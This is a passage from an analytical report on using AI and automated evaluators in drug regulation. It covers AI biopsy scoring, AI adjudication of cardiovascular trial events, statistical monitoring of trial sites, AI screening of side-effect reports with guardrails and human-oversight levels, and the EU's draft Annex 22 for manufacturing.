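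None of the five re-analyses included a pathologist's review, so they tested the tool outside its agreed context of use. A sponsor could not use such a re-analysis under the qualification to reverse a trial's failure. The FALCON 1 result still shows why a sponsor should commit to one reading method before anyone sees the outcomes, since a company that could choose between human and machine scores afterwards would have two chances of success.

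### Who answers for the score and for changes to the tool

The pathologist is accountable for each individual score, since the FDA says that pathologists are "fully responsible for final interpretation". If a workflow lets pathologists change a score only when they disagree with it by at least two points, they are also responsible for scores that they disagreed with by one point and could not change. A protocol could partly address this by letting the pathologist send a one-point disagreement to a colleague when it would decide whether a patient enters the trial or counts as a responder, though this would add work and lose some consistency.

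Responsibility for the tool itself lies with PathAI and the companies that use it. The EMA's qualification covers only the locked version, and the agency has no procedure for amending a qualification when the software changes. Any company that seeks approval for a medicine tested with AIM-NASH must therefore document in its application every change to the tool since the qualification, even minor ones, and explain their effect. If there are several major changes, the EMA suggests that the tool go through qualification again.

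The drug company depends on PathAI for most of this information. PathAI decides whether a change is major or minor, and only major changes require new validation. The EMA worried that small changes could add up, and the company replied that under its procedure each change is assessed together with earlier ones. PathAI will also monitor the tool in live trials, comparing samples of the tool's scores with those of expert panels and tracking how often pathologists disagree by one point and by two. It plans to collect extra cases at F0 and F1. The EMA supported the plan but warned that it might not fully cover drift. The agency said no established framework for drift exists yet.

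The model would be difficult for outsiders to check because PathAI does not release the code that trains and runs it, and the biopsy images are not public. Pulaski and colleagues did publish the code for their statistical analysis. Without access to the model's code, a sponsor can still check whether scores have changed by keeping a set of its own slides with known panel scores and running them through each new version.

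## Automated outcome adjudication and site monitoring in clinical trials

Many trials count events such as deaths, strokes or hospital stays, rather than comparing biopsy scores as a MASH trial would. Someone has to decide whether each event meets the trial's definition of an outcome. The sponsor must also decide whether it can trust the data from each trial site, usually a hospital or clinic. People make both judgements while the trial is running, and an error in either can change the result submitted to the regulator.

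### How a clinical events committee works

When a patient in a heart trial is hospitalized, the site reports the stay as a possible outcome. Its staff send a dossier with the discharge summary, laboratory results and doctors' notes to a clinical events committee. The committee's physicians, who usually do not know which treatment the patient received, compare the dossier with definitions that the trial's designers wrote in advance, a task called adjudication. On many committees, two members review each case and a third settles disagreements, as on the biopsy panels in MASH trials.

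Outcome adjudication is expensive, and committees often leave no clear record of their reasons. *Applications of AI in Event Adjudication* (Badrouchi, 2025) describes adjudication as one of the slowest and least transparent tasks in a trial, with verdicts that vary between reviewers. Software that quotes the sentences it based each verdict on could leave a better audit trail than physician committees do.

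It is also unclear how much committees improve a trial's result. In heart failure trials, according to *Centrally adjudicated vs. investigator-reported outcomes in randomized heart failure trials*, central adjudication did not change the estimated treatment effects or their precision, though there was some variation. Patients whose hospital stay a committee did not count as heart failure later died at about the same rate as patients whose stay it did count. Developers of adjudication software still use the committee's verdict as their reference standard, partly because no better one exists.

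### The INVESTED study

An early test across many hospitals used records from INVESTED, a trial that compared two influenza vaccines in 5,260 people with cardiovascular disease at 157 sites in the US and Canada. In *Natural Language Processing for Adjudication of Heart Failure*, Cunningham, Singh and colleagues (2024) ran a language-processing model called C3PO on the dossiers for 4,060 hospital stays to see whether it would work outside the one health care system where its developers had built and tested it. The trial's adjudication committee had attributed 1,074 of the stays (26%) to heart failure.

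C3PO agreed with the committee on 87% of stays, with a kappa of 0.69. It identified 94% of the heart failure stays but wrongly classified 16% of the others as heart failure. Because most stays had other causes, these rates amount to about 480 false positives and only 64 missed stays. Without further training, C3PO would have counted almost 40% more heart failure stays than the committee did.

The researchers then fine-tuned C3PO, training it further on half of the INVESTED stays. On stays not used for training, agreement rose to 93% and kappa to 0.82. A new model trained only on INVESTED records reached a kappa of 0.83. The committee's own reviewers agreed with each other 94% of the time, with a kappa of 0.85, so the software had come close to the limit this reference standard allows. But the improvement required about 2,000 committee verdicts from the same trial. A sponsor that followed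 this approach would have to pay for half of the adjudication before it could use the software for the rest.

### Sending uncertain cases to people

A later model avoided that drawback by learning from other trials. In *Natural Language Processing to Adjudicate Heart Failure Hospitalizations in Global Clinical Trials*, Marti-Castellote, Reeder and colleagues trained the model on three international trials and tested it in 2024 on a fourth, DELIVER, which compared the drug dapagliflozin with placebo. The model agreed with the committee on 83% of events and rated 16% as uncertain. If people had reviewed only the uncertain events, agreement would have risen to 91% and the committee's workload would have fallen by 84%.

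*The potential of artificial intelligence in clinical trials* reports 1,597 possible events, so by these percentages the model and the committee disagreed on about 270. If reviewers had checked the 256 or so events the model rated uncertain and reached the same verdicts as the committee, they would have corrected about 130 of these disagreements. The model was therefore right on only about half of the uncertain events, which suggests that the rating does pick out hard cases. The model was confident about the events in the other 140 or so disagreements, so no person would have reviewed them.

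Badrouchi's talk reports 96% agreement for DELIVER when the model was confident. The published results imply about 89%, so the talk probably used a stricter definition of confidence. A sponsor that chose the stricter definition would have to send more cases to human reviewers.

The 91% is also a calculated figure, because no reviewers worked alongside the software. In a real trial, reviewers might see the software's verdict first, and the experiments on automation bias suggest that some would follow it when it was wrong. A sponsor could avoid this by hiding the software's verdict until reviewers have recorded their own.

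### Language models in studies from 2025 and 2026

More recent systems use general-purpose language models and cover more kinds of event. *Using Artificial Intelligence to Adjudicate Major Adverse Cardiovascular Events in Clinical Trials* (Marti-Castellote, Badrouchi and colleagues, 2025) describes Auto-MACE, which runs OpenAI's o1-mini with a prompt the researchers wrote and refined. Auto-MACE also includes a separate model, trained on events that people had already adjudicated, that rates confidence in the system's decisions. The researchers tested Auto-MACE on PARADISE-MI, a trial of 5,661 patients who had had a heart attack.

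| Possible event | Number | Agreement, all events | Share rated confident | Agreement, confident events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 455 | 86% | 69% | 97% |
| Heart attack | 659 | 76% | 46% | 89% |
| Stroke | 167 | 84% | 81% | 88% |

Auto-MACE would have sent 529 of the 1,281 events (41%) to the committee, a much smaller reduction in workload than in DELIVER. About 59 wrong verdicts would have remained among the events it classified with confidence. Heart attacks were the hardest events to classify. Badrouchi says the software had trouble extracting numerical details such as the type and level of troponin, a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle. Doctors rely on those details to diagnose a heart attack.

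Definitions also differ between trials, so a model trained on one trial's definitions may wrongly apply them in another. Vemulapalli, Pena Guerra and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive AI for Cardiovascular Event Adjudication*, built a model on one trial, ODYSSEY OUTCOMES, and adapted it to another, EUCLID, using only 20 suspected events per outcome type. The model, ADAPT-CEC, found 86.4% of the events the committee had counted towards the main outcome, compared with 76.3% for GPT-4. When people took over the 30% of cases on which ADAPT-CEC was least certain, the figure rose to 95.6%.

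Even this hybrid was less reliable for individual types of event. Its F1 score, which combines missed events and false alarms into one number, was 0.80 for heart attacks. This means for every 100 heart attacks that both the hybrid and the committee counted, there were 50 that only one of them counted.

A language model can also make a first assessment before a dossier exists. In many trials, staff telephone patients to ask what has happened to them, then request hospital records for anything that might be an outcome. In *A large language model for clinical outcome adjudication from telephone follow-up interviews*, Shi, Wu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small model, Fu-LLM, to read transcripts of these calls. They tested it on 1,046 calls from three Chinese hospitals, with the judgement of three follow-up professionals as the reference standard.

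Fu-LLM answered 93.7% of all questions correctly, but only 82.7% of those about whether the patient had been in hospital. Without fine-tuning, the same model answered 25% of the hospital questions correctly. Fu-LLM found all 22 deaths and reported two that had not happened. Some errors came from outside the model, as when speech recognition turned another Chinese word into one that sounds like "dead". Fu-LLM also counted operations from before the trial as new ones. The two false reports of death would have done little harm, since staff check the records before an event counts. A missed hospital stay is more serious, because staff may never request the records that would reveal it.

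The weakest results come from a drug company, Eli Lilly. *Automating Adjudication of Cardiovascular Events Using Large Language Models* (Sivarajkumar, Ameri and colleagues, 2025) used data from the company's trials to test whether a model could tell cardiovascular deaths from other deaths. The system first extracts medical events from the patient's records. GPT-4 then considers each possible cause of death in turn, under the committee's guidelines, and combines the answers into a verdict. The verdicts matched the experts' on 68% of deaths. The extraction step found only 71% of the relevant events, so some of the evidence did not reach the model that gave the verdict.

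A second language model graded the written reasoning in 100 cases, scoring it 0.98 for logical consistency and 0.96 for following the guidelines, but 0.31 for getting the timeline right. About a third of the verdicts were wrong, so a reviewer who approves a verdict because its explanation is coherent and cites the right rules would approve many errors. Checking dates against the original records would be a better use of the reviewer's time.

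Current models would probably do better than GPT-4 and o1-mini, which are now old, but a sponsor could not assume this for its own trial. A model that runs on a vendor's servers may also change during the trial. Shi's team found that Fu-LLM gave more stable answers than successive versions of GPT-4. A small model that the sponsor runs itself is also easier to lock for the several years a large trial takes.

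Some systems are designed to keep changing during use, which makes them difficult to lock. *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication* (Oni, Sengupta and colleagues at Bristol Myers Squibb, 2026) describes a system that sorts cancer patients' treatment histories into successive lines of therapy. It sends the cases with the least support to clinicians and gives their decisions back to the model as precedents. The system selects patients for studies and does not judge trial outcomes. If a sponsor used the same design for outcomes, the model would judge later events with more precedents than earlier ones, so the sponsor would need to rerun the earlier events at the end.

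### How adjudication errors affect a trial's result

The developers also checked whether their software would have changed the trial's conclusion. They compared hazard ratios, which give the rate of events on one treatment relative to the other. A ratio below 1 favours the drug being tested.

| Trial | Committee | Software alone | Software with human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| DELIVER | 0.77 (0.67–0.89) | 0.76 (0.66–0.88) | not given |
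| PARADISE-MI | 0.90 (0.77–1.05) | 0.91 (0.78–1.07) | not given |
| EUCLID | 1.02 (0.93–1.13) | 0.98 (0.88–1.09) | 1.04 (0.94–1.15) |

The ratios are close, but they can stay close even when the software miscounts events. Suppose a committee counts 200 events on placebo and 150 on the drug, a ratio of 0.75. Software that misses a tenth of the events in both groups counts 180 and 135, and the ratio is still 0.75. Software that adds 50 false events to each group counts 250 and 200, and the ratio rises to 0.80. Missed events mainly reduce the trial's statistical power, while false events make the drug's effect look smaller.

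If a drug has no effect, software that errs equally in both groups will still produce a ratio near 1. EUCLID found no difference between its treatments, so nearly any such software would have reproduced its result. DELIVER is better evidence because its drug had a clear effect that errors could have hidden. But the site doctors' verdicts might have given much the same answer, if DELIVER resembled the other heart failure trials in which central adjudication made no difference.

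Adjudication errors matter most in a trial that aims to show that a drug is no more dangerous than an alternative. Random false events make the two groups look more alike, so a poor adjudicator would help the sponsor. A regulator should ask for the number of missed and false events, and not accept a similar hazard ratio as proof that the software works.

False events distort the ratio more than missed events do, so it makes sense to have people confirm every event the software flags before it is counted. *Assessment of Natural Language Processing of Electronic Health Records* (Lee, Kross and colleagues, 2023) tested this arrangement in a 2,512-patient trial whose outcome was a documented conversation about the goals of care. Software screened the records and people checked what it found. This identified 92.6% of the outcomes and saved many hours of reading, with little loss of statistical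 power.

All of this assumes that the software errs equally often in both treatment groups. A drug with a recognisable side effect could break that assumption, because the dossiers would differ between the groups. Shi's team found similar overall agreement in the two groups (93.4% and 93.9%). But on the question about medication, agreement was associated with treatment group even after adjustment for other factors. This association may be due to chance, since the team tested many factors on five questions. Even so, it is a reason for sponsors to compare error rates between groups separately for each outcome.

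### How central statistical monitoring works

Sponsors have traditionally checked sites by sending monitors, who compare the trial's database with the patients' original records. In a presentation on the French monitoring trial OPTIMON, Chêne and Journot (2006) put monitoring at 20% to 40% of the cost of research. Central statistical monitoring is meant to direct monitors to the sites that need visits.

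The first step is to compare sites with one another. An analyst chooses indicators, such as the share of missing data or the number of serious adverse events (harmful medical events, whatever their cause), and calculates what each site should report if it were typical. For example, if patients in a trial have 0.3 serious adverse events a year on average, a site with 40 patient-years of follow-up should report about 12. Suppose that it reports 3. The distance from the expected number, in standard deviations, is roughly:

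(observed − expected) / √expected = (3 − 12) / √12 = −2.6

The second step is to flag outliers. A typical site would report three events or fewer only about 0.2% of the time, so this site deserves attention. Its staff may be failing to report events, or its patients may be healthier. The threshold has to be strict because a large trial involves many comparisons. With 150 sites, ten indicators and a threshold that 5% of typical results would cross, the analyst should expect about 75 flags even if nothing is wrong.

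In the last step, the trial team adds up each site's flags, considers any other concerns and decides where to send a monitor. The visit shows whether the flags reflected a real problem. This method cannot find a fault that all sites share, such as a misleading question on a form, because no site stands out. A site that invents plausible, average data may also escape notice.

### Trials of monitoring plans

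Several prospective studies have compared plans for monitoring trial sites. People carried out these plans and none of the studies tested an AI judge, so they cannot show that software would judge a site well. Their designs are a good model for testing this.

*Risk-adapted monitoring is not inferior to extensive on-site monitoring* (Brosteanu, Schwarz and colleagues, 2017) reports the results of ADAMON, the most thorough study. The researchers randomly assigned 213 sites in 11 academic trials to one of two monitoring plans. Under the extensive plan, monitors checked all data for all patients. Under the risk-adapted plan, the checks depended on the trial's risks. In intermediate-risk trials, for instance, monitors checked key data for at least 50% of patients at sites with noticeable problems and at least 20% at other sites. Independent auditors who did not know which plan a site had followed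 later looked for major violations, such as missing consent or the inclusion of unsuitable patients.

The auditors found at least one major violation in 996 of 1,618 patients (62%). The two plans did about equally well, although extensive monitoring took 2.7 times as much time on site. Extensive monitoring could have reduced the share of patients with a violation by at most 8.2 percentage points. The researchers had planned for a violation rate of around 7%, and at that rate their margin allowed an increase to 12%. At the rate they found, the same margin allows an increase of about 13 points, but the result was well inside it.

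ADAMON shows that a great deal of checking can leave most errors in place, a problem Brosteanu's team attributed partly to overly complicated trial rules. It does not show that sponsors can do without site visits, because it excluded high-risk trials and every trial in it already had at least basic central monitoring. Its audit is worth copying in a test of an AI judge. Sponsors could randomly assign sites to monitoring with or without the software, then send auditors who do not know which sites had it.

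OPTIMON also randomly assigned sites to an adapted or intensive monitoring plan and excluded the riskiest studies. Cochrane's *New monitoring strategies for clinical trials*, a review of eight studies, combined OPTIMON's results with ADAMON's. The risk of a major or critical finding was 1.03 times as high with adapted monitoring as with extensive monitoring (95% interval 0.81 to 1.33), and the reviewers had moderate certainty that adapted monitoring was not inferior. Extensive monitoring cost up to 3.4 times as much, though the evidence for this was weaker.

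TEMPER tested whether flags identify the right sites, which is closer to what an automated evaluator would do. Stenning, Cragg and colleagues (2018), in *Triggered or routine site monitoring visits for randomised controlled trials*, studied three cancer trials that flagged sites for problems such as late forms, unanswered data queries and unusual rates of adverse events. Each time trial staff chose a flagged site to visit, the researchers matched it with a site of similar size and age that had few or no flags, and monitors visited both, for a total of 42 pairs of visits.

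Monitors found a new major or critical problem at 88.1% of the flagged sites and 81.0% of the matched sites. The difference of 7.1 percentage points could easily be chance (95% interval −8.3 to 22.5), so the high rate at flagged sites does not show that the triggers can pick out sites with problems. Any organisation that tests an AI judge on site data should therefore also inspect a sample of the sites that the judge passes.

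About half of the major findings concerned re-consent, in which a site must ask patients to sign a consent form again after new information appears. Before the first analysis, an independent committee had recommended a second analysis that excluded these findings. In that second analysis, the figures were 85.7% for flagged sites and 59.5% for matched sites, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Some of the difference may reflect a more thorough search, because more staff attended the visits to flagged sites and checked more consent forms there.

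A smaller study had more encouraging results. *Improving efficiency of on-site monitoring in multicentre clinical trials by targeting visits* (Knott, Valdes-Marquez and colleagues, 2015) compared 12 sites flagged by central statistical monitoring with nine others, including some that local teams had considered potentially problematic. A senior monitor found problems at 11 of the 12 flagged sites and two of the other nine, though most were minor. When Cochrane combined this study with TEMPER, flagged sites were 1.83 times as likely to have problems, but the confidence interval ran from 0.51 to 6.55, so the evidence does not settle whether flagging identifies problem sites.

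In the START trial, which examined when people with HIV should begin treatment, researchers tested whether annual site visits add anything to central and local monitoring. The substudy covered 4,371 participants at 196 sites. According to Cochrane, monitors found a major or critical problem for 6.4% of participants at sites with annual visits and 3.8% at sites without them. The visits cost about $2 million, or roughly $36,000 for each additional participant with such a problem if the two groups were the same size. None of the missed problems seriously affected patient safety or the trial's validity. An AI judge that reads every record would probably find more problems too, so a test of it should also measure whether those problems affect safety or validity.

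### The FDA's real-time trials and early-phase pilot

Faster reporting would leave adjudication committees and site monitors less time to check outcomes and site data. In an ordinary early-phase trial, sites send data to the sponsor, which analyses them and submits them to the FDA in batches. In April 2026 the agency announced "real-time" trials, in which its scientists can see outcomes as they emerge. The law firm Dechert reports that two are under way as proofs of concept: AstraZeneca's TRAVERSE, a phase 2 trial in mantle cell lymphoma, and Amgen's STREAM-SCLC, a phase 1b trial in small cell lung cancer. The FDA has validated the data sharing in TRAVERSE, which confirms that the data arrive but does not establish that each outcome is correct.

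The FDA also proposed a broader pilot to evaluate how AI could improve early-phase trials. It invited comments until 29 May 2026 and expected to select participants by August. RAPS's *FDA asked to clarify AI pilot objectives for early-phase clinical trials* reports that commenters from industry and universities asked the agency to explain its objectives and set up a governance structure with specific metrics and goals. They also suggested that it consider aligning its thinking with other regulators. Paradigm Health (2026), which supplies the technology for the real-time trials, announced its own response on 30 June.

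The request for metrics is reasonable, because errors do not average out in a small trial as they do in a trial of thousands. In a trial of 40 patients, each wrong verdict on whether a tumour has responded moves the response rate by 2.5 percentage points. Useful metrics would include how many outcomes only the software or only the physicians counted, and how often a verdict changed after the FDA saw it.

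None of these accounts includes results from the pilot. For *3 Views From Inside FDA's RTCT Pilot*, Schell interviewed three organisations taking part in the real-time initiative and found that questions about governance and oversight remained. The Expedited Investigational New Drug Pilot, whose final design the FDA announced on 15 September 2026, is a different programme.

### Responsibility for delegated work

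Sponsors seldom do all of this work themselves. They hire contract research organisations to monitor sites, universities to run events committees and, increasingly, technology companies to process the data. Regulators and drug companies agree on common standards through the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH). Its guideline on good clinical practice, ICH E6(R3), lets a sponsor transfer trial activities to a service provider, but the sponsor keeps ultimate responsibility for them, including the protection of participants and the reliability of the data.

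A sponsor remains responsible for a wrong count of heart attacks even if a vendor's model produced it. The sponsor therefore needs the right to inspect the model's version, prompt, confidence threshold and verdicts, and notice before the vendor changes any of them. It also has to decide who is responsible for the verdicts the model gives with high confidence. If physicians review only the uncertain cases, the adjudication committee cannot reasonably sign off on the others because it has never seen them. Reviewing a random sample of the confident verdicts would at least let the committee estimate how many are wrong.

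The sponsor profits if the drug succeeds, so its responsibility does not entitle it to shape the verdicts as it sees fit. A physicians' committee reduces this conflict of interest by working independently and without knowing who received which treatment. A sponsor that runs the software itself should fix the prompt and threshold before anyone sees results by treatment group, just as it should choose between human and machine biopsy scores in advance. Someone outside the company should hold the record of every run.

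## Automated screening of drug side-effect reports

Clinical trials are too small and too short to reveal every harm a drug can cause, so companies and regulators keep collecting reports of suspected side effects once the drug is on sale. This work is called pharmacovigilance. Each report from a doctor, pharmacist or patient becomes an individual case safety report, a standard record that companies and regulators can exchange. One regulator's database receives about 8,000 submissions a day, according to *Artificial intelligence in pharmacovigilance* (2025), a report by Working Group XIV of the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS). The group's members come from regulators, companies and universities.

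### From a doctor's letter to a database record

Suppose a doctor in Japan writes to a drug company about a 58-year-old woman whose skin turned yellow three weeks after she started one of its drugs. She is now in hospital.

At intake, someone has to translate the letter into English and copy its contents into the company's safety database. At one company in the CIOMS report, a translation program has drafted the English text since 2021, and a person checks every draft. The checkers now correct fewer than 10% of the drafts, and the company is considering checking only a sample. Like a low override rate, this figure could also mean that the checkers are reading less carefully.

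Another company ran a pilot in which GPT-4 read the source documents and filled in the database fields. Staff corrected an average of 2.4 out of 69.4 fields per case, and the company estimated that the process saved them 39% of their time, or about 20 minutes per case. Accuracy varied by field, from 60% to 100% for reports from patient support programmes. Only four people did the timed work, and CIOMS does not report how many errors they missed.

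The company then checks that the report is valid, which requires an identifiable reporter, an identifiable patient, a suspected reaction and a suspected product. The letter has all four, but a program that did not recognise a misspelt product name could reject it.

The next step is to search for duplicates, because the hospital may have reported the same woman separately. Counting her twice would make the drug look more dangerous, and merging her report with another patient's would make it look safer. A database of a million reports contains about 500 billion possible pairs. If 10% of the reports have a single duplicate, only 50,000 of those pairs are real duplicates. A program that wrongly matched one pair in a million would produce 500,000 false matches, ten for every real duplicate.

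One regulator, apparently the FDA although CIOMS does not name it, has built a program to find duplicate reports. The program sets aside pairs of reports with little in common, scores the similarity of the rest using both database fields and free text, and groups the likely duplicates. It then picks one report to represent each group, and later statistical searches are meant to leave out the others. In early research, an algorithm found 77% of known duplicate pairs among vaccine reports but only 13% among reports on other biological products. In both sets, at least 95% of the pairs it flagged were real duplicates. The developers have since improved the algorithm, and by July 2025 the program had screened more than 30 million past reports.

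People cannot check output on that scale, and the regulator did not yet have a solid quality assurance plan, though it intended to run periodic audits. No one had studied how removing the duplicates affects the search for new side effects. The regulator uses this automated evaluator daily, with less oversight after deployment than the two companies' tools, whose output people checked in full.

Coding turns the doctor's words into standard terms. "Skin turned yellow" might become "jaundice" in MedDRA, the medical dictionary that regulators use. The Uppsala Monitoring Centre, which runs the World Health Organization's global database of side-effect reports, uses AI to code the names of medicines. Several codes can be acceptable for the same words, so a code that differs from the reference standard is not always wrong.

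The company must also decide whether the case is serious. A reaction is serious if, for example, it causes death, threatens life, leads to a hospital stay or disability, or causes a birth defect. Seriousness differs from severity, since a severe headache may meet none of these criteria. The woman's case is serious because she is in hospital. Some companies and the Swedish medicines regulator already use software to triage incoming reports.

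A medical assessor then judges whether the drug could have caused the reaction. One company trained a model on 50,000 past cases and tested it on 20,000 others, using its experts' earlier verdicts as the reference standard. The model identified 90% of the drug-reaction pairs that the experts had judged to be related. Of the pairs the model called related, the experts had judged 78% to be related.

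*Confident but unsupported*, an audit of language models that assess liver injury caused by drugs, warns that a model can treat a lack of retrieved evidence as reassurance. New drugs have little published evidence, so a model that does this would tend to clear a drug when doctors know least about it.

### Missed serious reports and false alarms

The last step is submission to the regulator. Under EU medicines law, a company has 15 days to send a serious report to EudraVigilance, the EMA's database, whichever country the report comes from. It has 90 days to send a non-serious report from inside the EU and does not have to send non-serious reports from elsewhere. If software wrongly classed the Japanese woman's case as non-serious and nobody noticed, European regulators might never receive it.

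A missed serious report can delay the discovery of a danger to everyone who takes the drug, whereas a false alarm takes up a few minutes of a reviewer's time. Misses are also likely to cluster, because a program that does not recognise how doctors describe a new reaction may miss most reports of it, although a few good reports can be enough to start an investigation.

Suppose that 500 of 10,000 reports are serious, and that an evaluator has 95% sensitivity and 90% specificity:

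| | Flagged as serious | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious | 475 | 25 | 500 |
| Not serious | 950 | 8,550 | 9,500 |
| Total | 1,425 | 8,575 | 10,000 |

People review 1,425 reports instead of 10,000, but the software misses 25 serious ones. Reviewers also make errors. If they wrongly downgrade 5% of the serious reports they see, they miss another 24.

A company can lower the threshold so that the software flags more reports. If this raised sensitivity to 99% and reduced specificity to 70%, people would review 3,345 reports and the software would miss five serious ones. The company would read 96 extra reports for each additional serious case it found. The extra work would be easier to justify for a new product with little safety data than for one that doctors have prescribed for decades.

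The company also needs to know what test data its figures for sensitivity and specificity came from. Serious reports are uncommon, so testers often add more of them to the test data. If half the test reports were serious, 90% of this evaluator's flags would be correct, compared with 33% in the example above. CIOMS warns about this effect, and also warns that testers who use simple rules to find the extra cases may choose ones that are easy to recognise, which inflates the measured sensitivity.

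### A sample audit of the unflagged reports

Without an audit, nobody would know about the 25 missed reports. Suppose auditors read a random tenth of the unflagged reports, about 858. Including the flagged reports, people would read 2,283, still less than a quarter of the total. The auditors would expect to find two or three serious cases and would have about a 7% chance of finding none.

The audit is most useful for showing when the evaluator gets worse. If the evaluator's sensitivity dropped to 80%, it would miss 100 serious reports, and the auditors would expect to find ten of them. A company could decide in advance to investigate whenever an audit finds seven or more missed reports. It would then have about an 88% chance of noticing the drop, and about a 1% chance of a false alarm if sensitivity were still 95%.

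A smaller sample is much less informative. If auditors read 300 unflagged reports and found no serious cases, the software could still have missed about 85, which would put its sensitivity at 85%. The auditors could find more errors by choosing suspicious reports, such as those that mention a hospital, but they could not use that sample to estimate the overall miss rate. A company could reasonably use both kinds of sample and keep the results separate.

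### Guardrails for language models

Screening for seriousness depends on the text in the database being correct. A language model that translates or summarises a report can make up a drug name or omit a reaction, and every later step would rely on the error. Guardrails are automated checks on a model's input or output, meant to catch such mistakes. *The Need for Guardrails with Large Language Models in Medical Safety-Critical Settings* (Hakim, Painter and colleagues, 2024) tested three of them on a model that turned Japanese side-effect reports into English. The drug company GSK funded the study and supplied the reports.

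Drug safety experts compared 210 of the model's translations with reviewed human ones and judged only 73 (35%) to be clinically accurate, so its output needed checking. They found wrong drug names or other drug information errors in 127, and wrong or missing reactions or outcomes in 149. A pilot with 20 translations had found drug errors in only two, so a small test can be badly misleading, although the reviewers may also have been stricter in the main study. The model was small and is now old, so newer ones would probably make fewer errors.

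The first guardrail checks whether an incoming document looks like a side-effect report. It converts the text into a list of numbers representing its content, then measures the distance to the most similar reports in the training data. The researchers tested it with 80 real reports and 25 other documents, including 14 Wikipedia articles and seven fake case reports. It separated the two groups moderately well, scoring 0.80 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

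Wikipedia articles are an easy test, since a company is more likely to receive product complaints and general enquiries that resemble side-effect reports. More seriously, the guardrail measures how unfamiliar a document is, so it may also flag a report of an entirely new reaction. Hakim and colleagues suggest that a company could either discard flagged documents or send them for review. Only review is safe, because discarding them could remove the most important reports.

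The second guardrail looks for drug names that appear in only the original or only the translation. It uses a company dictionary that links brand names to generic ones, and checks reactions against MedDRA in the same way. A mismatch stops normal processing until another program or a person resolves it. In 20 randomly chosen cases, the guardrail caught every drug name that the reviewers said the model had made up.

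This is the study's best result, but 20 cases are too few to show that the guardrail catches every such error. Even if each case had contained one invented name, a perfect score would be compatible with a true miss rate of up to 14%. The guardrail also missed some misspelt drug names when the correct spelling appeared elsewhere in the translation. Because it only compares lists of names, it would not detect an error in which the model attributed a reaction to the wrong one of two drugs the patient was taking. When checking reaction names, it often found mismatches even in human translations, perhaps because many of these names contain ordinary words.

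The third guardrail highlights words about which the model was uncertain. At each step, a language model assigns a probability *p* to every possible next word or part of a word. The guardrail calculates the entropy of these probabilities:

uncertainty = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

The uncertainty is 1 if two words are equally likely, and about 0.08 if one has a probability of 99% and the other 1%. The researchers expected high uncertainty to indicate errors, but when they averaged the scores over each case, the clinically accurate translations had *higher* uncertainty than the inaccurate ones. These averages do not show whether individual highlighted words were wrong, and the paper gives only one example at the word level. Until someone tests the highlighting properly, a reviewer who concentrates on the highlighted words may be checking the wrong ones.

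The guardrail that worked best compares the output with the source, without relying on the model's confidence. The systematic review *Large Language Models in Adverse Drug Reaction Detection and Pharmacovigilance* similarly concludes that language models are more practical for narrow tasks with checkable answers than for fully autonomous safety assessment.

### How much human oversight CIOMS recommends

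CIOMS describes three degrees of human involvement, taken from the European Commission's ethics guidelines. With a human in the loop, a person can intervene in every decision, for instance by confirming each verdict on seriousness. With a human on the loop, the software works more independently while people monitor it, as in the sample audit above. A human in command decides whether to use the software and for which tasks.

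The right degree of human oversight depends on how much influence the software has and how much harm an error could do. CIOMS contrasts a missed duplicate report, which has little or no effect on patients, with the late discovery of a very serious reaction to a widely used drug. It expects some human oversight in every case, and a company that leaves people out of a process should justify this with a risk assessment. A company may start by checking a large share of the output and reduce the share as evidence accumulates.

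If performance falls, people should increase their checks again. For example, CIOMS suggests that if the software misses serious cases, people might review every report it classed as non-serious until they understand the problem. In the worked example, that would add 8,575 reports. A company that had cut its staff to match the lighter workload could not review them within 15 days, yet CIOMS also expects automation to make the workforce smaller and less experienced. This makes its advice to have a continuity plan especially important.

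Better software can also make the reviewer's task harder, because people are more likely to miss errors when errors are rare. CIOMS suggests countering automation bias with exercises that use simulated data or planted false positives. A company worried about missing serious cases should plant false negatives too.

The draft report received more than a thousand comments during public consultation, according to Drug Safety Matters, the Uppsala Monitoring Centre's podcast. The final version can still be criticized as too general. The working group chose principles over technical guidance because AI changes quickly, which is a fair reason, but the report gives no acceptable miss rate or minimum audit sample. Two companies could both follow it while one missed five serious reports in 10,000 and the other missed 25. CIOMS could have asked each company to set and publish its own limit, since a single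 limit for all drugs would make little sense.

The evidence for reducing oversight is also thin. CIOMS acknowledges little research in pharmacovigilance on how well people and AI perform together. Its own case studies predate the guidance, and the two on intake describe systems in which people still checked everything. Those two support using AI to prepare work for a reviewer, but they provide little evidence about what happens when the reviewer sees only a sample.

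### Who answers in law

The company that holds the marketing authorisation, the licence to sell the drug, is legally responsible for the drug's safety reporting, even when a contractor or a program does the work. The same is true of a trial sponsor. For example, a vendor owns the translation program and checks every translation, but the company using it is still accountable and inspects a sample itself. The EMA expects authorisation holders to validate and monitor any AI they use in pharmacovigilance and to document its performance. In the EU, CIOMS advises companies to declare AI components in the pharmacovigilance system master file, a description of the safety system that inspectors can examine.

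EU law also requires the company to have a qualified person for pharmacovigilance, who must live and work in the EU. This person is responsible for setting up and maintaining the safety system, and the company must give them enough authority to influence how the system works. The appointment does not relieve the company of its own duties.

Software can weaken the qualified person's authority if important choices look like technical settings. A vendor that raises the threshold for flagging a report as serious also decides how many serious reports the company will miss. The qualified person should approve such a change before it takes effect, and needs to see the audit results for the unflagged reports as well as the figures for time saved.

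## The EU's draft rules for AI in drug manufacturing

A drug can also harm patients because of a manufacturing fault, such as a crack that lets bacteria into a vial. Manufacturers look for these faults before they sell a batch, and automated evaluators can do part of that work. The EU's proposed rules for such software are in Annex 22, a planned addition to its guide to good manufacturing practice. The six-page draft is unusually specific about how a company should test an automated evaluator.

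### Who wrote Annex 22 and where it stands

According to the European Commission's *Stakeholders’ Consultation on EudraLex Volume 4*, the EMA's working group of manufacturing inspectors drafted the annex with PIC/S. EMA's *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026) names Ib Alstrup of the Danish medicines agency as the drafting group's rapporteur. The Commission and PIC/S published the text on 7 July 2025 and took comments until 7 October. Because PIC/S has members outside Europe, the rules are likely to spread beyond the EU.

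The draft drew about 1,300 comments, according to EMA (2026) notes from a February meeting with industry. At that time, the agency expected to publish the final document by the end of the year. By June it expected to publish in early 2027, according to EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026) of a meeting on data and AI. That date would fit with EMA's *The 3-year work plan for the Inspectors Working Group* (2026), which sets a target of the last quarter of 2026 for sending a final text to the Commission. Annex 22 was still a draft on 4 November 2026, when Pharmaceutical Online published Bhandari's column about it.

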